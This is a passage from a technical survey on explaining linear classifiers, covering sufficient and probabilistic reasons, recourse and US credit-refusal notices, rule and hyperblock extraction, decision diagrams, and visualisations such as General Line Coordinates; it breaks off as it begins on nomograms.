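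A list of twenty-nine thousand reasons is too long to explain a decision, and a single reason chosen from it can mislead. A lender that may pick any sufficient reason for a refusal can leave out an embarrassing feature without telling the applicant anything false. A partial solution is to report the features that belong to every reason. These are exactly the features that could each reverse the decision on their own, and they can be found without listing the reasons, by checking which losses are at least as large as the margin. For the patient, the margin is 4, so size (9) belongs to every reason, but growth (3) and shape (2) do not. Often, though, the reasons have no feature in common, as with the hundreds of thousands of reasons in the earlier example of a rule that requires 11 of 21 features.

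### Long reasons and weaker guarantees

A reason can also be too long. In *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, Fernandes and Rocha (2026) calculated smallest reasons for logistic regressions on ten datasets. The table gives the average number of features in a reason for five of these datasets.

| Dataset | Features | Smallest sufficient reason | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
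| Diabetes | 8 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Credit card | 29 | 15.8 | 0.2 |
| Spam | 57 | 28.2 | 1.2 |
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | 784 | 253.2 | 0.2 |

The breast cancer figure is remarkable because one or two measurements have to outweigh the largest opposing effect all the others could have together. More often, a guarantee takes about half of the features, and nobody can take in a reason with 253 pixels. Calculating that reason took 23 milliseconds, so computing time isn't the obstacle.

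The classifiers in this study could also abstain, leaving a case to a human when its score fell between a lower and an upper threshold. An abstention is harder to guarantee than a decision, because the score must stay within both thresholds. Suppose the clinic sends everybody with a score between 10 and 20 to a specialist. Size and growth are still enough to guarantee this for our patient, because shape can only move the score between 12 and 16. Size and shape are no longer enough, because growth could raise the score to 26. In Fernandes and Rocha's experiments, reasons for abstaining contained an average of 533 pixels for handwritten digits and always contained all eight features for diabetes.

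Anchors gives much shorter rules because it only requires the decision to stay the same in 95% of samples. *Probabilistic reasons* formalize this weaker requirement. A probabilistic reason is a set of features that, when fixed while the others vary at random, keeps the decision the same with at least a chosen probability. For example, suppose a rule needs at least 30 of 100 yes/no features to be present, and a case has all 100. Guaranteeing the decision requires fixing 30 features. But if every feature is left to be present or absent at random with even odds, about 50 will be present, so the decision is more than 99.9% certain with no features fixed. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) notes that there is no limit to how much smaller a probabilistic reason can be than a set that guarantees the decision.

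The same example shows that a reason can be empty. Suppose that every value in the illustrative ranges is equally likely and the features are independent. For the tumour patient, fixing size alone then gives "cancer" with a probability of 99.2%, which is a useful short reason. But fixing nothing gives 92.7%, so at a standard of 90% the reason would be empty. These probabilities would change in a more realistic population, where most tumours are small. Fernandes and Rocha found empty reasons in the credit card data, where nearly all cases belong to one class. Anchors often returned a rule with no conditions there, so its rules averaged 0.2 conditions.

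Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, want to keep the short reasons but calculate their probabilities exactly instead of sampling. They object that explanations from sampling programs can fit both outcomes. A bank, for example, might give one applicant a reason for refusal that also applies to someone it accepted. A probabilistic reason can also fit both outcomes, but it comes with a figure for how often this happens. Exact calculation requires counting combinations, which Izza and colleagues keep manageable for naive Bayes by using whole-number points. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) adds that Anchors puts no limit on the length of its rules, since it adds features until it meets the target. The 2026 paper's own explanations are linear functions rather than sets of features, so readers must again interpret coefficients.

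### Wider limits and impossible cases

Another way to make a reason more informative is to widen its limits. The patient's size and growth contribute 12 points when anything above 10 would do. Spending the spare 2 points on growth gives "size at least 30 mm² and growth above 2%". Spending them on size gives "size above 23.3 mm² and growth at least 6%", and one can also split them. Each version covers more patients than the original rule and tells this patient how much room there is. But there are infinitely many ways to split the spare points, so somebody has to choose. Fernandes and Rocha plan to add such limits to their method and cite several recent papers on them, including one from 2025 on ensembles of decision trees. (The next section turns to boxes of this kind that cover a whole dataset.)

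*A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (Ji and Darwiche, 2023) does the same for categories. Its example is Susan, a patient who is over 55 and overweight, with blood type A. A classifier labels her susceptible to a disease. The ordinary sufficient reason is that she is over 55 and has blood type A. "Over 55, with blood type A or B" is a better explanation because it shows that type B would have led to the same decision.

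Another objection is that the guarantee covers cases that cannot exist. In the most accurate of the reoffending classifiers, "25 or under" has a coefficient of 0.5 and "46 or over" has one of −16.4. If this classifier predicts that a 22-year-old will be rearrested, the algorithm assigns a loss of only 0.5 to "25 or under" and 16.4 to "not 46 or over", so the reason will probably include "not 46 or over". But nobody who is 25 or under can be 46 or over, so fixing the first feature also fixes the second.

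A guarantee that ignores such facts is still valid, because it covers all the real cases along with the impossible ones, but the reason may be longer or odder than necessary. Gorji and Rubin, whom Fernandes and Rocha cite, studied sufficient reasons under constraints on the inputs in 2022. With these constraints, a linear classifier's worst case is no longer the sum of separate losses, so sorting the features may not find the smallest reason. Probabilistic reasons exclude impossible cases only if the probabilities come from real combinations of features. A calculation that assumes independent features also counts people who could not exist.

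### What would have to change

A sufficient reason explains what keeps a decision in place, but somebody who wants a different decision needs to know what would overturn it. Ji and Darwiche call a minimal set of features that can overturn a decision a *necessary reason*, and others call it a contrastive explanation. The decision for the tumour patient has two necessary reasons. The first is size, which can reverse the decision alone if it falls by 4 / 0.3 = 13.3 mm². The second is growth and shape, which can reverse it only together, since setting both to zero leaves 9 points.

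Sufficient and necessary reasons determine each other. Every sufficient reason must contain at least one feature from every necessary reason, because otherwise somebody could overturn the decision without changing any feature in the sufficient reason. The only minimal sets that meet this condition are size with growth and size with shape.

When features are categorical, knowing which ones to change is not enough to reverse a decision, because the new values also matter. Changing Susan's weight to normal and her blood type to AB flips her decision, but changing them to underweight and type B does not. Ji and Darwiche therefore look for conditions for which any violation reverses the decision. For Susan, any combination of type O blood and a weight other than overweight reverses it.

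Advice on how to obtain a better decision goes by the name of *recourse*, and it usually aims for the smallest change. For numeric features, "smallest" brings back the trouble with units. Suppose one measures a change by its straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the features. With size in mm², the smallest change that brings the patient's score down to 10 is:

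size −2.4 mm², shape −3.2, growth −4 percentage points

With size in cm², the smallest change reduces size by 0.133 cm², or 13.3 mm², and barely changes the other two features. The rule and the patient are the same, but one answer spreads the change over three features and the other puts nearly all of it on one. Counting the features that change avoids this dependence on units, as sufficient reasons do, but it treats a tiny change and a huge one as equal. Scaling each feature by how hard it would be for the person to change would be better, though the model does not contain that information.

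### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or notice of their right to receive them, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's guidance document *Circular 2023-03* (2023) quotes the regulation's requirement that the reasons be "specific" and indicate the "principal reason(s)". It adds that the notices help people correct lenders' mistakes and improve their credit.

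The official commentary on the regulation, which the Federal Reserve reproduces, explains how to get these reasons from a credit score. The lender may look for the features on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender must name any feature that was a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car.

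Comparing an applicant's points for a feature with the average for all applicants gives that feature's contribution relative to the average case, as in the section on scaling. Lenders do explain single refusals with a linear model, but they need the applicant's values and the averages as well as the coefficients.

An invented scorecard shows how the methods differ. It accepts anyone with at least 60 points, and this applicant has 44.

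| Feature | Maximum points | Applicant | Average, all applicants | Average near the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 20 | 34 | 26 |
| Income | 30 | 12 | 21 | 17 |
| Length of residence | 15 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Age of car | 15 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 44 | 72 | 61 |

Compared with all applicants, this one falls furthest behind on payment history (14 points), then income (9) and length of residence (7). Compared with applicants near the pass mark, this one falls furthest behind on length of residence (8 points), then payment history (6) and income (5). A notice with three reasons would list the same features under either comparison, but a notice with only one reason would list a different feature under each.

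For a refusal, the worst-case loss on a feature is the number of points the applicant could still gain on it: 20 for payment history, 18 for income, 13 for length of residence and 5 for the car. The fixed features must account for more than 40 of these points. The two sufficient reasons are therefore payment history and income together with either length of residence or the car. The applicant does better than average on the car, but it appears because even a perfect length of residence would leave the total at 57, too low for approval, if the other three features stayed the same. A lender that named the car as a reason would probably not meet the regulation's standard, since the car would not be a reason under either comparison with an average.

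The applicant needs 16 more points, which either payment history or income could supply on its own. Length of residence is the top reason when the applicant is compared with applicants near the pass mark, but it could not supply all 16 points. Somebody who took that reason as advice and stayed at the same address for years could still be refused. The notice doesn't have to prevent this misunderstanding, because the commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short or by how much. The averages show where an applicant is weak compared with other people, which is a fair reading of "principal reasons", but recourse requires a separate calculation. It also requires judgement about what a person can change, since nobody can quickly repair a record of missed payments.

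The law has changed recently, though apparently not on this point. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew dozens of guidance documents, including Circular 2023-03 and an earlier circular on credit decisions made with complex algorithms (Federal Register, 2025). Such guidance is generally not binding, and its withdrawal left the regulation in place. The bureau then amended Regulation B in April 2026. According to the summary on CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the bureau no longer recognises liability for neutral practices that have discriminatory effects, has narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and has restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes concerns the reasons for a refusal. They took effect on July 21, 2026, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. *Trump Administration Sued Over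 Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two civil rights and community groups challenged them in court in October.

From January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado will also have to show customers all the data that an AI system used to refuse them a loan or an account, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). An applicant could then discover that the bank had the wrong income on file. Working out whether the correct income would have changed the decision would still require the coefficients and the threshold.

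## Replacing the whole classifier with a set of rules

A sufficient reason explains one decision, and it also applies to any other case that meets its conditions. With enough such rules to cover every case, one could do without the weighted sum altogether. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give an example with three yes/no features, where a case is positive if

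1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52

Three rules make exactly the same decisions as the classifier: a case is positive if it has A without C, B without C, or both A and B. These rules are easier to understand than the coefficients. A and B have the same influence on the decision, although the coefficients make A look more important.

For numeric features, the rules need ranges. A *hyperblock* is a rule that gives a lower and an upper bound for each feature, such as:

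size 30 to 60 mm², shape 2 to 8 and growth 6% to 20% means cancer

A hyperblock is a rectangle when there are two features and a box when there are three, so "box" is a convenient name for any number of features. A new case gets the class of the box that contains it.

### Growing and merging boxes

Huber and colleagues describe two ways to build boxes from data. One grows intervals along a single feature:

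1. Sort the cases by their values on the feature.
2. Start at one case and extend the interval to the next value, as long as all the cases inside, or nearly all, belong to the same class.
3. When the next value would let in too many cases of the other class, save the interval and start a new one beyond it.
4. Do this for every feature, and make a box from the interval that contains the most cases.
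5. Set those cases aside and repeat with the rest.

The other method merges small boxes into larger ones:

1. Treat every case as a box of zero size.
2. Take two boxes of the same class and draw the smallest box that contains both. For each feature, this box has the lower of the two lower bounds and the higher of the two upper bounds.
3. Keep the joint box if all the cases inside it belong to that class.
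4. Continue until no box can grow any further.
5. Then allow merges that let in a few cases of the other class, up to a chosen percentage.

Neither method needs a linear classifier. To explain an existing one, Huber and colleagues run the two methods one after the other and add a check against its classifications. An interval can expand to include a case only if the box and the linear classifier assign that case to the same class. Two boxes can merge only if the linear classifier assigns every case inside the merged box to that box's class.

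### Breast cancer and radar signals

Huber and colleagues tried this on two public datasets, one of breast tumours labelled benign or malignant and one of radar signals from the ionosphere labelled good or bad.

| | Breast cancer | Ionosphere |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 9 | 34 |
| Cases | 683 | 351 |
| Accuracy of linear classifier | 98.1% | 90.9% |
| Boxes | 26 | 45 |
| Boxes with only one case | 13 | 27 |

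Some boxes are impressively large. One contains 345 breast cancer cases and misclassifies only one of them, which the linear classifier also gets wrong.

The case counts in the paper are inconsistent. The breast cancer boxes contain 732 cases in total, more than the dataset has, because some boxes overlap. For the ionosphere data, the paper gives a total of 381 cases, but the two classes have 225 and 126, which makes 351. The reported accuracy of 90.88% matches 319 correct decisions out of 351. The paper later states that the boxes cover "all 224 cases", which would leave out more than a third of the data.

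The linear classifier gets 319 cases right and 32 wrong on the ionosphere data. One box of 100 cases contains five of the errors, and each of the 27 single-case boxes contains one. If no case is in two boxes, these are all 32 errors, and the algorithm has put most of them in boxes of their own.

This makes it unclear what the boxes explain. Huber and colleagues say that the boxes "exactly reproduce" the linear classifier, but also that the boxes are more accurate than it, mainly because of the single-case boxes. A box that gives a misclassified case its true class contradicts the linear classifier, so the two statements cannot both be right. The gain in accuracy is also worth little, because a box around one case applies only to new cases with exactly the same values. Anyone can reach 100% accuracy on known data by giving each case its own box, unless two identical cases belong to different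 classes. Huber and colleagues agree that many single-case boxes would be undesirable, but say that their experiments did not produce many. That is hard to accept when such boxes make up half of one set and 60% of the other.

The single-case boxes may still be useful as a list of unusual cases for an expert to examine, which is one purpose Huber and colleagues suggest for them.

### Testing the worst corner

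The algorithm compares the boxes with the linear classifier only on the cases in the data. A box can pass this check even if the classifier would reject many possible cases inside it. Suppose that two patients have cancer according to the tumour rule, one with a large tumour that is barely growing and the other with a small tumour that is growing fast:

| | Size (mm²) | Shape | Growth (%) | Score |
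|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 40 | 4 | 1 | 14.1 |
| Second patient | 5 | 6 | 25 | 16.4 |
| Lowest corner of the joint box | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3.6 |

The joint box runs from 5 to 40 mm² in size, 4 to 6 in shape and 1% to 25% in growth. The algorithm may merge the two patients' boxes if the data include no patient in the joint box whom the rule puts in the negative class. But the joint box also includes small tumours that are barely growing. It would label a patient with such a tumour "cancer" although the score is 3.6, far below the threshold of 10.

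A simple test rules this out:

lowest score in the box = sum of cᵢ × (lower bound if cᵢ is positive, upper bound if cᵢ is negative)

If this lowest score exceeds the threshold, the classifier assigns every possible case in the box to the positive class. For a negative box, swapping the bounds gives the highest score, which must not exceed the threshold. Both checks rely on a fact that Williams and Kovalerchuk (2025) prove for positive coefficients in *Boosting of Classification Models with Human-in-the-Loop Computational Visual Knowledge Discovery*, that every score in a box lies between the scores of its bottom and top corners. They use it to study regions where the classes overlap, not to test rules.

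The test takes one multiplication per feature and would prove that a box agrees with the classifier everywhere inside it, not only at the data points. It would be easy to add to the merging step, but it would block merges like the one above, so the final set would probably contain more boxes. A box that passes may still be wrong about patients, since it repeats any errors the classifier makes inside it.

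### The number of rules in an exact translation

Suppose a classifier has nine yes/no features, each with a coefficient of 1, and labels a case positive if it has at least five of them. The smallest equivalent set of rules has one rule for each of the 126 ways of choosing five features from nine, such as "features 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5" and "features 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6". Each case with exactly five features needs its own rule, because a correct rule that covers the case must require all five. Otherwise, the rule would also accept a case with only four.

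With 15 features and a majority of eight, the number of rules rises to 6,435. The original classifier can be described simply as "at least eight of the 15", so the weighted sum is the better explanation in this example.

Allowing some errors reduces the number of rules, at least for very large models. In *Approximating Boolean Functions with Disjunctive Normal Form*, Yang and Tan (2020) approximate a majority vote over n features with about 0.69 × 2ʷ rules. Each rule requires w randomly chosen features, where w is √n divided by the permitted share of errors. A case with exactly half of the features has about an even chance of satisfying at least one rule, and this chance rises quickly with more features and falls with fewer. The number of rules grows much more slowly than in an exact translation, but the theorem does not specify the constants. Taken literally, the formula gives w = 100 for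 100 features and a permitted error of 10%, so each rule would have 100 conditions. The result does not help with a model of nine or 15 features.

For numeric features, no finite number of boxes can exactly match a sloping boundary. Take two features that run from 0 to 1 and a classifier that is positive when x₁ + x₂ > 1. The positive cases form a triangle that covers half of the square. One box inside the triangle can cover at most half of it, by having its lower left corner at (0.5, 0.5). With k boxes in the best positions, their edges form a staircase that leaves k + 1 small triangles uncovered along the boundary:

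uncovered area = (k + 1) × ½ × (1 / (k + 1))² = 1 / (2(k + 1))

Nine boxes therefore miss 5% of the square, which is a tenth of the positive cases if cases are spread evenly. Reducing the missed area to 1% of the square takes 49 boxes. Letting the boxes cross the boundary roughly halves the error, but some boxes then contain cases the classifier rejects.

With two features, halving the gap between the boxes and the linear boundary takes about twice as many boxes. With three features it takes about four times as many, and with nine about 256 times as many. The 26 breast cancer boxes are therefore very unlikely to follow the boundary closely everywhere. They can match it on the data because real tumours fill only a small part of the feature space.

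Kovalerchuk and colleagues admit that the set of rules for a linear boundary can be large but argue that nobody has to store or read all of it. Software can generate the rule for each new case on request. To judge the classifier as a whole, an expert can pick cases at random and check whether the rules for those cases make sense. This avoids the problem of size, but the expert sees only a sample of explanations for single decisions and still has no readable replacement for the classifier.

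### Cutting boxes from the boundary

Another approach derives its boxes from the classifier's formula, so they pass the worst-corner test automatically. Fung, Sandilya and Rao (2005) describe it for linear support vector machines and other linear classifiers in a patent application, *System and method for feature identification in digital images*. They wanted to help doctors accept computer diagnosis, and they reported that the American drug regulator might set a lower barrier for systems that could explain their conclusions. They call linear classifiers "black-box" systems and say that telling an expert that a weighted sum is above or below a threshold is "completely non-intuitive".

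The method works as follows for one class:

1. Reverse the features with negative coefficients and rescale all features to run from 0 to 1.
2. Find the best box with one corner at zero and the opposite corner on the boundary. "Best" can mean the largest volume or the most training cases.
3. Divide the space outside the box into n pieces that don't overlap, where n is the number of features.
4. Repeat in each piece that still contains training cases of the class, until the boxes cover them all or the method reaches a limit on the number of repetitions.

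The largest box has a simple formula. It gives each feature an equal share of the points available before the score reaches the threshold. If a share would take a feature past the end of its range, the feature stops there and the others divide what is left. For the tumour rule's negative class, 10 points are available, so each feature gets 3.33:

size up to 11.1 mm², shape up to 8.3 and growth up to 6.7% means no cancer

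On the illustrative ranges, this rule covers about 28% of the volume in which the classifier finds no cancer. The rest of that volume splits into three pieces, which contain tumours larger than 11.1 mm², tumours within that size but with shape above 8.3, and tumours within both limits but with growth above 6.7%. For the larger tumours, 6.67 points are left, and the next box covers sizes from 11.1 to 18.5 mm², with shape up to 5.6 and growth up to 4.4%. Each box leaves up to three new pieces, and the boxes soon become small.

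*Rule Extraction from Linear Support Vector Machines via Mathematical Programming* (Fung, Sandilya and Rao, 2008) proves that the method converges for both meanings of "best" and tests it on data that include medical images of lung cancer. But the rules fully match the classifier only in the limit. In practice the method stops once it has covered the training cases, so a new case may fall in a gap between boxes.

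Fung and colleagues suggest continuing until some box covers the new case, but they warn that the box may be too small to be a useful explanation. The largest box that contains the case is also flawed, because the case often lies on its surface. They prefer to draw a perpendicular line from the case to the boundary, then centre a box on the case with one corner where the line meets the boundary. However, the direction of the perpendicular depends on the features' units, so this method brings back a problem that rules were supposed to avoid.

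### Decision diagrams

A list of separate rules is an inefficient way to write down a majority vote. A *decision diagram* asks about one feature at a time, always in the same order, and follows a different branch for yes and no. Unlike in a tree, branches can join again. In a majority vote, it doesn't matter which features were present, only how many, so all paths with the same numbers of yes and no answers can lead to the same question. The diagram therefore stays small:

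| Features | Minimal rules for a majority | Questions in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 9 | 126 | 25 |
| 15 | 6,435 | 64 |

Other linear classifiers are harder to convert. Shi and colleagues give an upper limit on the diagram's size that grows in proportion to 2^(n/2) for n features, so each additional pair of features can double the diagram. If the coefficients and the threshold are whole numbers, the size is at most proportional to n times the sum of their absolute values. Shi and colleagues therefore multiplied decimals by a constant and rounded them to whole numbers, which allowed them to convert classifiers with hundreds of features, whereas an earlier method had managed only dozens. As with counting, each extra decimal place can make the diagram ten times larger.

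Chubarian, Joyce and Turán (2025), in *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width*, cite a proof that some linear classifiers need diagrams of exponential size, so any fast method has to approximate. They consider approximation natural because a trained model is already an approximation. Their method, which applies to naive Bayes and related classifiers, weights each error by how likely that case is under the classifier's own probability model, so mistakes on very unlikely combinations of features count for little.

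A diagram with thousands of questions is too large for people to read, but software can search it. A program can quickly count the positive cases or find how many features would have to change to reverse a decision. It can also average that number over all possible cases to measure how fragile the classifier is. Shi and colleagues join the diagrams of single neurons to analyse whole neural networks in this way. They found that two networks trained on the same handwritten digits could both be very accurate but differ greatly in how easily their decisions changed. A diagram is usually unnecessary for explaining a single decision, because the sorting method of Marques-Silva and colleagues finds a reason directly from the coefficients.

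### Fewer and simpler boxes

Snyder, Gallagher and Kovalerchuk (2025), in *Fully Explainable Classification Models Using Hyperblocks*, try to make sets of boxes short enough to read. Their boxes come directly from the data and don't imitate a linear classifier. They simplify the boxes in three ways:

- They remove a feature's bounds from a box if doing so lets in no training case of another class.
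- They assign each training case to the largest box that contains it and delete the boxes left with too few cases.
- They combine two boxes that differ on one feature into a single rule with an either-or condition, such as "width 1 to 2 or 4 to 5", again only if no case of another class gets in.

On the breast cancer data, an earlier version of the method needed an average of 37.7 boxes with 339.3 conditions in total, each a range for one feature. The simplified version needs about 10 boxes with 28 conditions. Its accuracy on cases held back from training was 96.6%, compared with 97.7% for the earlier version, 96.9% for a random forest and 95.4% for linear discriminant analysis. A doctor can read rules this short in a minute. One box with four conditions covers 93% of the benign cases, and another with a single condition covers 31% of the malignant ones.

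The method was also tested on distinguishing 2s from 7s in images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. Simplification reduced the average number of boxes from 127 to 44 and the number of conditions from about 76,000 to 749. Accuracy rose from 98.3% to 98.9%, which suggests that the deleted boxes had mostly fitted noise. A linear classifier for the same task has 784 coefficients and a threshold, so it is about as long as the simplified set of rules.

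With all ten digits, the rules are no longer readable. After simplification, 2,534 boxes with about 1.43 million conditions remain, while a linear classifier with a separate score for each digit needs fewer than 8,000 numbers. The boxes cover only 70% of the test images. For the rest, the system takes a vote among the most similar training images, counting two pixels as similar if they differ by less than a set amount. The combined accuracy is 94.4%, better than the 92.4% that Snyder and colleagues cite for a linear discriminant but well below the 99.8% of a good neural network. They argue that a person can still trace each decision through the boxes, but few people would, because the boxes have more than 500 conditions each on average.

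The breast cancer model also uses similar cases to classify a new case when no box applies, so its 96.6% accuracy does not come from the rules alone. When a new case is in several boxes, the model decides by a vote among them, so the explanation may involve more than one rule.

### Rules or coefficients

Like sufficient reasons, boxes mean the same thing in any units. Growing and merging depend only on the order of the values, so even replacing a feature with its logarithm would give the same boxes. No rule adds blood pressure to temperature, and a doctor can compare each bound with medical knowledge. Huber and colleagues give the example of an expert who limits the boxes for healthy people to temperatures between 35 and 38 °C. Correcting one box this way leaves the others unchanged, whereas correcting a coefficient changes every patient's score.

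The drawback is that a box has a hard cutoff on every feature. Under the rule "size at least 30 mm² and growth at least 6%", a tumour of 29.9 mm² fails however fast it is growing. The linear classifier also has a sharp threshold, but a little more growth can make up for a little less size, which is often more plausible. Its score also shows how close a case is to the threshold, while a box shows only whether the case is inside. A large set of boxes can approximate the trade-off between size and growth with many small steps, but then the rules are no longer short.

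Removing conditions is also risky. When Snyder and colleagues drop a feature's bounds, the rule applies whatever value that feature has, and the only evidence for this is that no training case contradicts it. With 683 cases and nine features, most combinations of values never occur in the data, so a short rule may be a stronger claim than the long one it replaced.

Correlated features are as interchangeable in rules as in weighted sums. If a tumour's length and width are nearly proportional, "length at least 20 mm" and "width at least 18 mm" select almost the same patients. The simplification method checks one feature at a time, so it drops the bound it checks first and then has to keep the other. Snyder and colleagues set the order of these checks by the coefficients of a linear discriminant function, so unstable coefficients can determine which features a doctor sees in the rules. Rules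 also do not separate causes from the effects of treatment, as the rule-based pneumonia model showed.

Huber and colleagues argue that there is no reason to keep the linear classifier if the boxes are more accurate. This is sensible if accuracy means accuracy on new cases, which their 2023 experiments with boxes did not measure. The 2025 breast cancer results come closer, but the lead of 1.2 percentage points over linear discriminant analysis is small when accuracy ranged from 92.5% to 100% between test sets. Neither paper tests whether doctors understand or use the boxes better than coefficients. A more accurate set of rules can also replace a linear classifier without explaining it. If a bank still decides with the weighted sum, an applicant needs to know why that sum fell short, and a box that would have accepted the applicant does not explain this.

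## Showing a linear decision in plots, nomograms and points tables

If a bank decides with a weighted sum, a rejected applicant needs to see how the bank calculated it. Boris Kovalerchuk and his co-authors regard bare coefficients as quasi-explanations and draw the sum as a picture. Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin defend linear models but train them differently, so that the coefficients are a few small whole numbers that fit in a short table. Doctors have long used such tables, as well as nomograms, which are printed scales for adding up a risk.

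### The score as a path

*General Line Coordinates* are a family of plots that draw each case as a line in two dimensions without losing any of its values. More common methods, such as principal component analysis, reduce a case with ten features to a single point, from which nobody can recover the ten values. Huber and colleagues describe GLC-L, the version for linear classifiers:

1. Divide every coefficient by the largest one in absolute value, so that they all lie between −1 and 1. Divide the threshold by the same number.
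2. Turn the size of each scaled coefficient, k, into an angle, arccos k. A coefficient of 1 gives a horizontal arrow, and one near 0 gives an almost vertical arrow.
3. For each case, draw one arrow per feature at that feature's angle. Its length is the feature's value, and it starts where the previous arrow ended.
4. Read the score off the horizontal axis, directly below the tip of the last arrow.

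An arrow of length x at an angle of arccos k extends k × x to the right, so the horizontal distances add up to the scaled score. For the patient with the tumour, the path looks like this:

| Feature | Scaled coefficient | Angle | Arrow length | Distance right | Distance up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.6 | 53.1° | 30 | 18 | 24 |
| Shape | 0.8 | 36.9° | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Growth | 1 | 0° | 6 | 6 | 0 |
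| Total | | | | 28 | 27 |

The scaled threshold is 10 / 0.5 = 20, so the path ends 8 units beyond it and the decision is "cancer". The height of 27 does not affect the decision.

In *Constructing Interactive Visual Classification, Clustering and Dimension Reduction Models for n-D Data*, Kovalerchuk and Dovhalets (2017) point the arrow left if the coefficient is negative. In the wage model, adding 20 years to both a worker's age and experience moves the worker's path far to the right for experience and almost all the way back for age. A table of coefficients doesn't show that these two moves nearly cancel for real workers.

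The picture is less helpful when one of the features is a suppressor. For the score "blood pressure − 0.5 × age", the path for the ill 70-year-old goes 145 units right for blood pressure, then 35 units left for age, and ends at 110, just past the threshold of 105. The picture shows that age lowers the score, but not that this adjusts the blood pressure for age, so it is as easy to misread as the coefficient.

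### The same patient in square centimetres

Measuring the tumour in cm² changes the whole path. Size now has the largest coefficient, 30, so its arrow is horizontal, but the arrow is only 0.3 long. The arrows for shape and growth are almost vertical, at about 89°. The path ends at 0.467, beyond the threshold of 0.333, so the decision hasn't changed. But the path now looks like a tall, nearly vertical line in which shape and growth seem to contribute nothing.

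This can lead to a wrong decision. Kovalerchuk and Dovhalets simplify a model by removing features whose arrows are close to vertical. In cm², that would remove shape and growth, leaving the patient with 9 points, which is below the threshold of 10. They tested the method on images of the digits 0 and 1, where all 484 features are pixel brightnesses in the same unit. Removing 235 pixels lowered accuracy by only 0.28 percentage points, but keeping just 91 lowered it to 84%.

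Rescaling every feature to run from 0 to 1, as Kovalerchuk and Dovhalets did for a dataset of voice recordings, removes the dependence on units. With the illustrative ranges, the tumour rule's coefficients become 30 for size, 4 for shape and 15 for growth, and the angles are 0°, 82° and 60° in either unit. But the angles then depend on the lowest and highest values in the data, so one mistyped tumour size can change the plot.

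### Where the classes overlap

A plot of all the cases also shows how well the score separates the classes. GLC-L draws one class above the horizontal axis and the other below it, with the threshold as a vertical line. A user can drag this line and see the number of errors change. On the breast cancer data, Kovalerchuk and Dovhalets show positions of the line where the classifier misses no malignant tumour.

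Huber and colleagues also mark the zone between the lowest-scoring and the highest-scoring misclassified cases. In their breast cancer plot, this zone contains 153 of the 683 cases (22.4%), including all 13 that the classifier gets wrong. The classifier misclassifies about one in 12 cases inside the zone and none outside it, so a doctor might order another test for a patient whose path ends there. The zone is based only on known errors, so new errors can still fall outside it.

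As a worst case, Huber and colleagues trained a new linear classifier only on the cases outside the zone and tested it on the harder cases inside. It got 79.7% of them right, compared with 98.1% for the original classifier on all the data. On the ionosphere data, the zone covers more than half of the cases, which a reader couldn't tell from the overall accuracy of 90.9%.

With hundreds of cases, the lines cover each other. Two boxes that have no point in common can still overlap in the plot. Huber and colleagues therefore take a feature that separates the boxes and draw it a second time, as a vertical arrow. This lifts one box above the other without changing any score, because a vertical arrow has a coefficient of zero. *General Line Coordinates in 3D* (2024) adds a third dimension for data that are hard to separate visually in two.

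Kovalerchuk and Dovhalets list "simple to understand for a non-expert in Machine Learning" among the advantages of their method. But their five case studies measure accuracy, and the eight in the paper by Huber and colleagues mostly do too. These results don't show whether a doctor or a loan applicant can read the paths.

### Parallel coordinates

*Parallel coordinates* suit boxes better than weighted sums. Each feature has a vertical axis, with the axes side by side, and each case is a line that crosses every axis at the case's value. A box is a band between its lower and upper bounds, and a case belongs to the box if its line stays within the band on every axis. For the rule "size 30 to 60 mm², shape 2 to 8 and growth 6% to 20%", the patient's line touches the bottom of the band at size and growth and runs through the middle at shape.

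Such a plot doesn't show the score, which depends on all the features together, so it can't show whether the linear classifier agrees with a box. One way to check is to draw the box's corners in GLC-L. The joint box from the discussion of rules covers sizes from 5 to 40 mm². Its lowest corner scores 3.6, and that corner's path ends at 7.2, far short of the threshold of 20, so the classifier would reject some cases that the box accepts.

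A band can also suggest cases that don't exist. Williams and Kovalerchuk, in their work on boosting, drew a box around the misclassified flowers in a small iris dataset. Neither the upper nor the lower edge matched a real flower, because each combined extreme values from different flowers. They proposed a tighter outline that follows only the lines of real cases.

Parallel coordinates become as crowded as GLC-L when there are many features. Williams and Kovalerchuk (2025), in *High-Dimensional Data Classification in Concentric Coordinates*, replace the straight axes with circles around a common centre and let users rotate, resize and reorder them. They acknowledge that a screen has room for only so many circles and that people can analyse only so many at once. For a dataset with 166 features, their software relies on panning and zooming.

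### Effect plots and nomograms

An *effect plot*, which Molnar's textbook describes, shows how much each feature contributes across many cases. For each feature, it has a box plot of the cases' values multiplied by the feature's coefficient, with the box covering the middle half of the cases. A mark can show where one person falls. Changing a feature's unit doesn't change these products, so the plot stays the same. The width of a box resembles a standardised coefficient, but the plot also shows skew and outliers, which a single number cannot show.

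The boxes, like standardised coefficients, depend on the population. An effect plot also treats each feature separately. For the wage model, it would show wide boxes for both experience and age, but it would not show that the two effects nearly cancel for almost every worker.

A *nomogram* turns the whole classifier into a set of printed scales:

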